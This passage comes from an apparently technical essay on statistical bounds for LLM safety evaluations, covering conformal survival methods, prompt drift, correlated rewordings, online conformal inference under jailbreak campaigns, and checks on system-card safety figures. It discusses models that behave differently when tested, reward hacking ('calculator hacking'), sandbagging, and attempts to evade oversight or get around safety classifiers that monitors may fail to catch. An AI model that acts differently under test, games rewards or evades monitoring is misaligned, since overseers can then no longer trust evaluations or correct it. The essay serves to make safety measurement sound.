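Jin and Ren assume that the outcome of every calibration case is known. Censored runs violate this assumption, but an evaluator can instead fix the selection rule in advance, for example by selecting all prompts with a predicted time above 10,000. The coverage theorem for known censoring weights then applies to the selected prompts as a population of their own. However, the calibration set is smaller. If the rule selects a tenth of 45,000 prompts and the weight cap is 10, the mean-square margin at 90% coverage rises from 1.3 to 4.6 percentage points.

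The false coverage rate is a weaker target. It is the average share of selected cases whose bounds fail, with the share counted as zero when nothing is selected. With a single new prompt, any bound with 90% marginal coverage keeps this rate below 10%. If the developer selects that prompt 5% of the time and its bound fails every time it is selected, the false coverage rate is still only 5%.

### Screening for low-risk prompts

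Sometimes the evaluator needs only a list of prompts that are likely to stay safe for t generations. *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring* controls the share of mistakes on such a list. The method begins with a survival model and calculates a p-value for each new prompt:

(1 + weight of early failures that looked at least as safe) / (1 + weight of all observed failures).

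An early failure is a prompt that failed by generation t. It looked at least as safe as the new prompt if its predicted chance of surviving to its own failure time was no lower than the new prompt's predicted chance of surviving to t. Each observed failure has an inverse-censoring weight. If these weights total 999, and the early failures that looked at least as safe as the new prompt account for 9 of that, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01.

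The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for limiting false discoveries, then uses the p-values to choose which prompts to list. With 200 new prompts and a tolerated error share of 10%, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.1 × k/200, and lists the k prompts with the smallest p-values. For example, if k is 40, the 40th smallest p-value is at most 0.02. In large samples, on average at most 10% of the listed prompts will fail by generation t.

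Sesia and Svetnik tested the method on simulated patients, aiming to list those with more than an 80% chance of surviving past a set time. Of the patients selected by the survival model without calibration, fewer than 60% survived that long. Survival in the calibrated lists reached 80% once the training set was large enough. These tests used a version meant to list a patient only if the model's own estimate also passed the threshold. The printed formulas for that version have the minimum and maximum swapped, so following them would list more patients instead of fewer.

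Like the p-values, this guarantee depends on the censoring model and is asymptotic, although Yang and Zhao note that there is a finite-sample version whose error term shrinks as 1/√n.

A hard limit on generations causes another problem because the denominator counts only observed failures. In the earlier example, with a failure rate of 0.001 and a limit of 100 generations, only about 9.5% of prompts show a failure. The p-values for a low-risk list are then about ten times too large, and the list may be empty. An evaluator who knows the censoring probabilities could instead use the number of calibration prompts as the denominator, because the true weights would add up to that number on average if every failure time were observable.

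### Drift, related prompts and new versions

Reweighting corrects for a known change in the prompt mix, but an unnoticed change can move coverage in either direction. Suppose 28% of jailbreaks and 8% of ordinary prompts fail before their bounds. With 10% jailbreaks, coverage is 90%. If their share rises to 30%, coverage falls to 86%. The drop can be no larger than the total variation distance between the two mixes, which here is 20 percentage points. An evaluator can estimate the new mix by sampling recent prompts, assuming that traffic does not change again before the bounds are used.

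Related prompts mainly cause overconfidence. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 rewordings of each of 50 requests and sees no failures in 1,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the unsafe-event rate would be 0.3%. If all the rewordings of a request succeed or fail together, there are only 50 independent observations and the bound is 5.8%. More generally, with n runs in total, m rewordings per request and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the estimated rate has the same variance as an estimate from n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. In this example, that is about 149 runs if ρ = 0.3.

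The time bound of Davidov and colleagues allows any dependence between generations from the same prompt but requires the prompts to be independent. When prompts are related, the evaluator can average the weighted errors within each family of related prompts and count families instead of prompts. If 45,000 prompts come in 4,500 families of ten, the margin is again 4.6 percentage points. This correction assumes that the families are independent draws and that the evaluator has identified them correctly.

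A new model version needs fresh calibration because, as Dubey and Huo showed, keeping the old threshold can let the miss rate rise well above its target. But a small calibration set gives only a weak guarantee. With 100 labelled questions and a 10% target, their method guarantees with 98.75% confidence that the miss rate is at most 17.5%.

They also replayed recorded model scores to test whether their betting monitor could detect harmful changes. It raised an alarm within 5,000 queries in all 210 runs with a harmful change, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change. The monitor needs a label for whether each answer set was right. To apply it to a time bound, an operator would have to follow deployed prompts up to their bounds or choose in advance which ones to leave out.

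### What online methods guarantee

Online conformal methods adjust to changing populations without trying to estimate the change. Adaptive conformal inference, the comparison method in the agent experiments, updates its working error level after each case:

next level = current level + η × (α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. A lower level gives more cautious bounds. At zero or below, the method returns a trivial bound that cannot fail.

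Adding up the updates over N cases shows that the average miss rate equals α plus (first level − last level)/(ηN). The level can fall only slightly below zero, which limits how far the miss rate can exceed α. With α = 10%, η = 0.01 and a first level of 10%, at most 11.1% of the bounds fail over 1,000 cases. This holds for any sequence of prompts, even one chosen by an attacker.

As with PROBE, a good average gives no guarantee for the next case. Each success raises the level by 0.001, so 500 harmless prompts in a row raise it from 10% to 60%. If a jailbreak campaign then begins, the bounds are very optimistic, and it takes 56 failures in a row to bring the level back to 10%. The long-run average can be correct even though nearly all the failures occur during the attack.

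The average also relies on the audit function's labels to count misses. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (Xi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that label errors cause a lasting gap between the actual miss rate and the target. The paper removes this gap with a modified loss function whose average over the label errors equals the loss under correct labels. This correction assumes that errors are uniform across labels and occur at a known rate, but an audit function usually has different rates of false alarms and missed events.

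### Behaviour that differs under test

Importance weights change only how much each tested prompt counts, so they cannot correct for a model that answers the same prompt differently in deployment.

No statistical method can give a useful upper bound on the rate of unsafe answers in deployment from test data alone if the model may behave differently once deployed. Two models could behave identically in every test, but in deployment model A behaves as it did in testing while model B always gives unsafe answers. Any upper bound computed from the test data has the same distribution for both models. A 95% bound that is valid for model B must equal 1 at least 95% of the time, so it must equal 1 that often for model A too. The evaluator has to assume a limit on how much behaviour differs between testing and deployment, or collect data on deployed behaviour.

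One exception is when the model reacts to something in the prompt's text, such as an obviously artificial scenario. The evaluator may then be able to treat the difference as covariate shift, provided the test set also contains prompts without that cue.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. But a model's behaviour can differ in a test even if the model doesn't recognise it as one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI report a case where the testing environment probably caused such a difference.

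In one study, researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next response. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses with the rates after release. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting what training rewards instead of doing the task properly). The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the measured rate after release was 35.2.

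After release, the researchers repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment, which removed the difference in prompts. They concluded that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Most of the 21-fold error would therefore have remained if only the prompt weights had been improved.

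Most forecasts were much closer, generally within a factor of two to five. However, the simulation scored no better on average than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as its predecessor. It did better mainly for behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

The most direct remedy is to release the model to a limited group and audit a random sample of real conversations. If 30,000 independent conversations contain no unsafe event, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.01% on the unsafe-event rate. This assumes that early users resemble later ones and that the audit function works on real traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, the programming interface and conversations with file attachments, so their production rates may not apply to those uses. Outside evaluators usually have no access to production data, but in the same study, simulations based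 on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, gave weaker but still informative forecasts.

### Checking published safety figures

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, during internal use, "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" involved attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately.

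| Condition | Information in the card's executive summary | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate audit | No detection rate for the monitoring | If monitoring catches half of the attempts, the true rate is twice the measured one |
| Known sampling error | No sample size or confidence level | The figure is not a confidence bound |
| Independent observations | A count of completions, with no count of separate tasks | Related completions would widen any interval |
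| Same population | Internal use | Outside users may make different requests |
| Same behaviour | Real work instead of staged tests | The figure avoids much of the test-deployment problem |

A 95% upper bound of 0.01% on the rate of attempts per completion would take about 30,000 independent completions if none contains an attempt, or about 170,000 if ten do. The rate per task can be much higher. If an agent's task takes 200 completions and each independently has a 0.01% chance of an attempt, about 2% of tasks contain at least one. At the same average rate, that share is lower if attempts cluster in a few tasks.

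The summary also states that monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), malicious actions or evasion of oversight. If monitoring detects a share s of such events, n clean completions give an upper bound of about 3/(ns) on their rate. For evasion of oversight, s could be close to zero, because a successful attempt is one that monitoring misses. Evaluators can estimate s by planting known examples in the monitored traffic, if the planted examples are as hard to detect as real ones.

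Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to harmful requests 98.45% (± 0.46%) of the time with standard thinking and 99.06% (± 0.36%) with extended thinking. If these are 95% intervals, each margin is the size expected from about 2,770 independent responses.

The overall harmless-response rate is 98.76% (± 0.29%), which puts the harmful-response rate between 0.95% and 1.53%. That margin comes from treating the results of the two modes as independent. If both modes used the same prompts, their errors would probably be correlated, and the margin could be as large as 0.41 points. The interval also covers only single responses to English test prompts, and does not account for labeling errors or differences between those prompts and real use.
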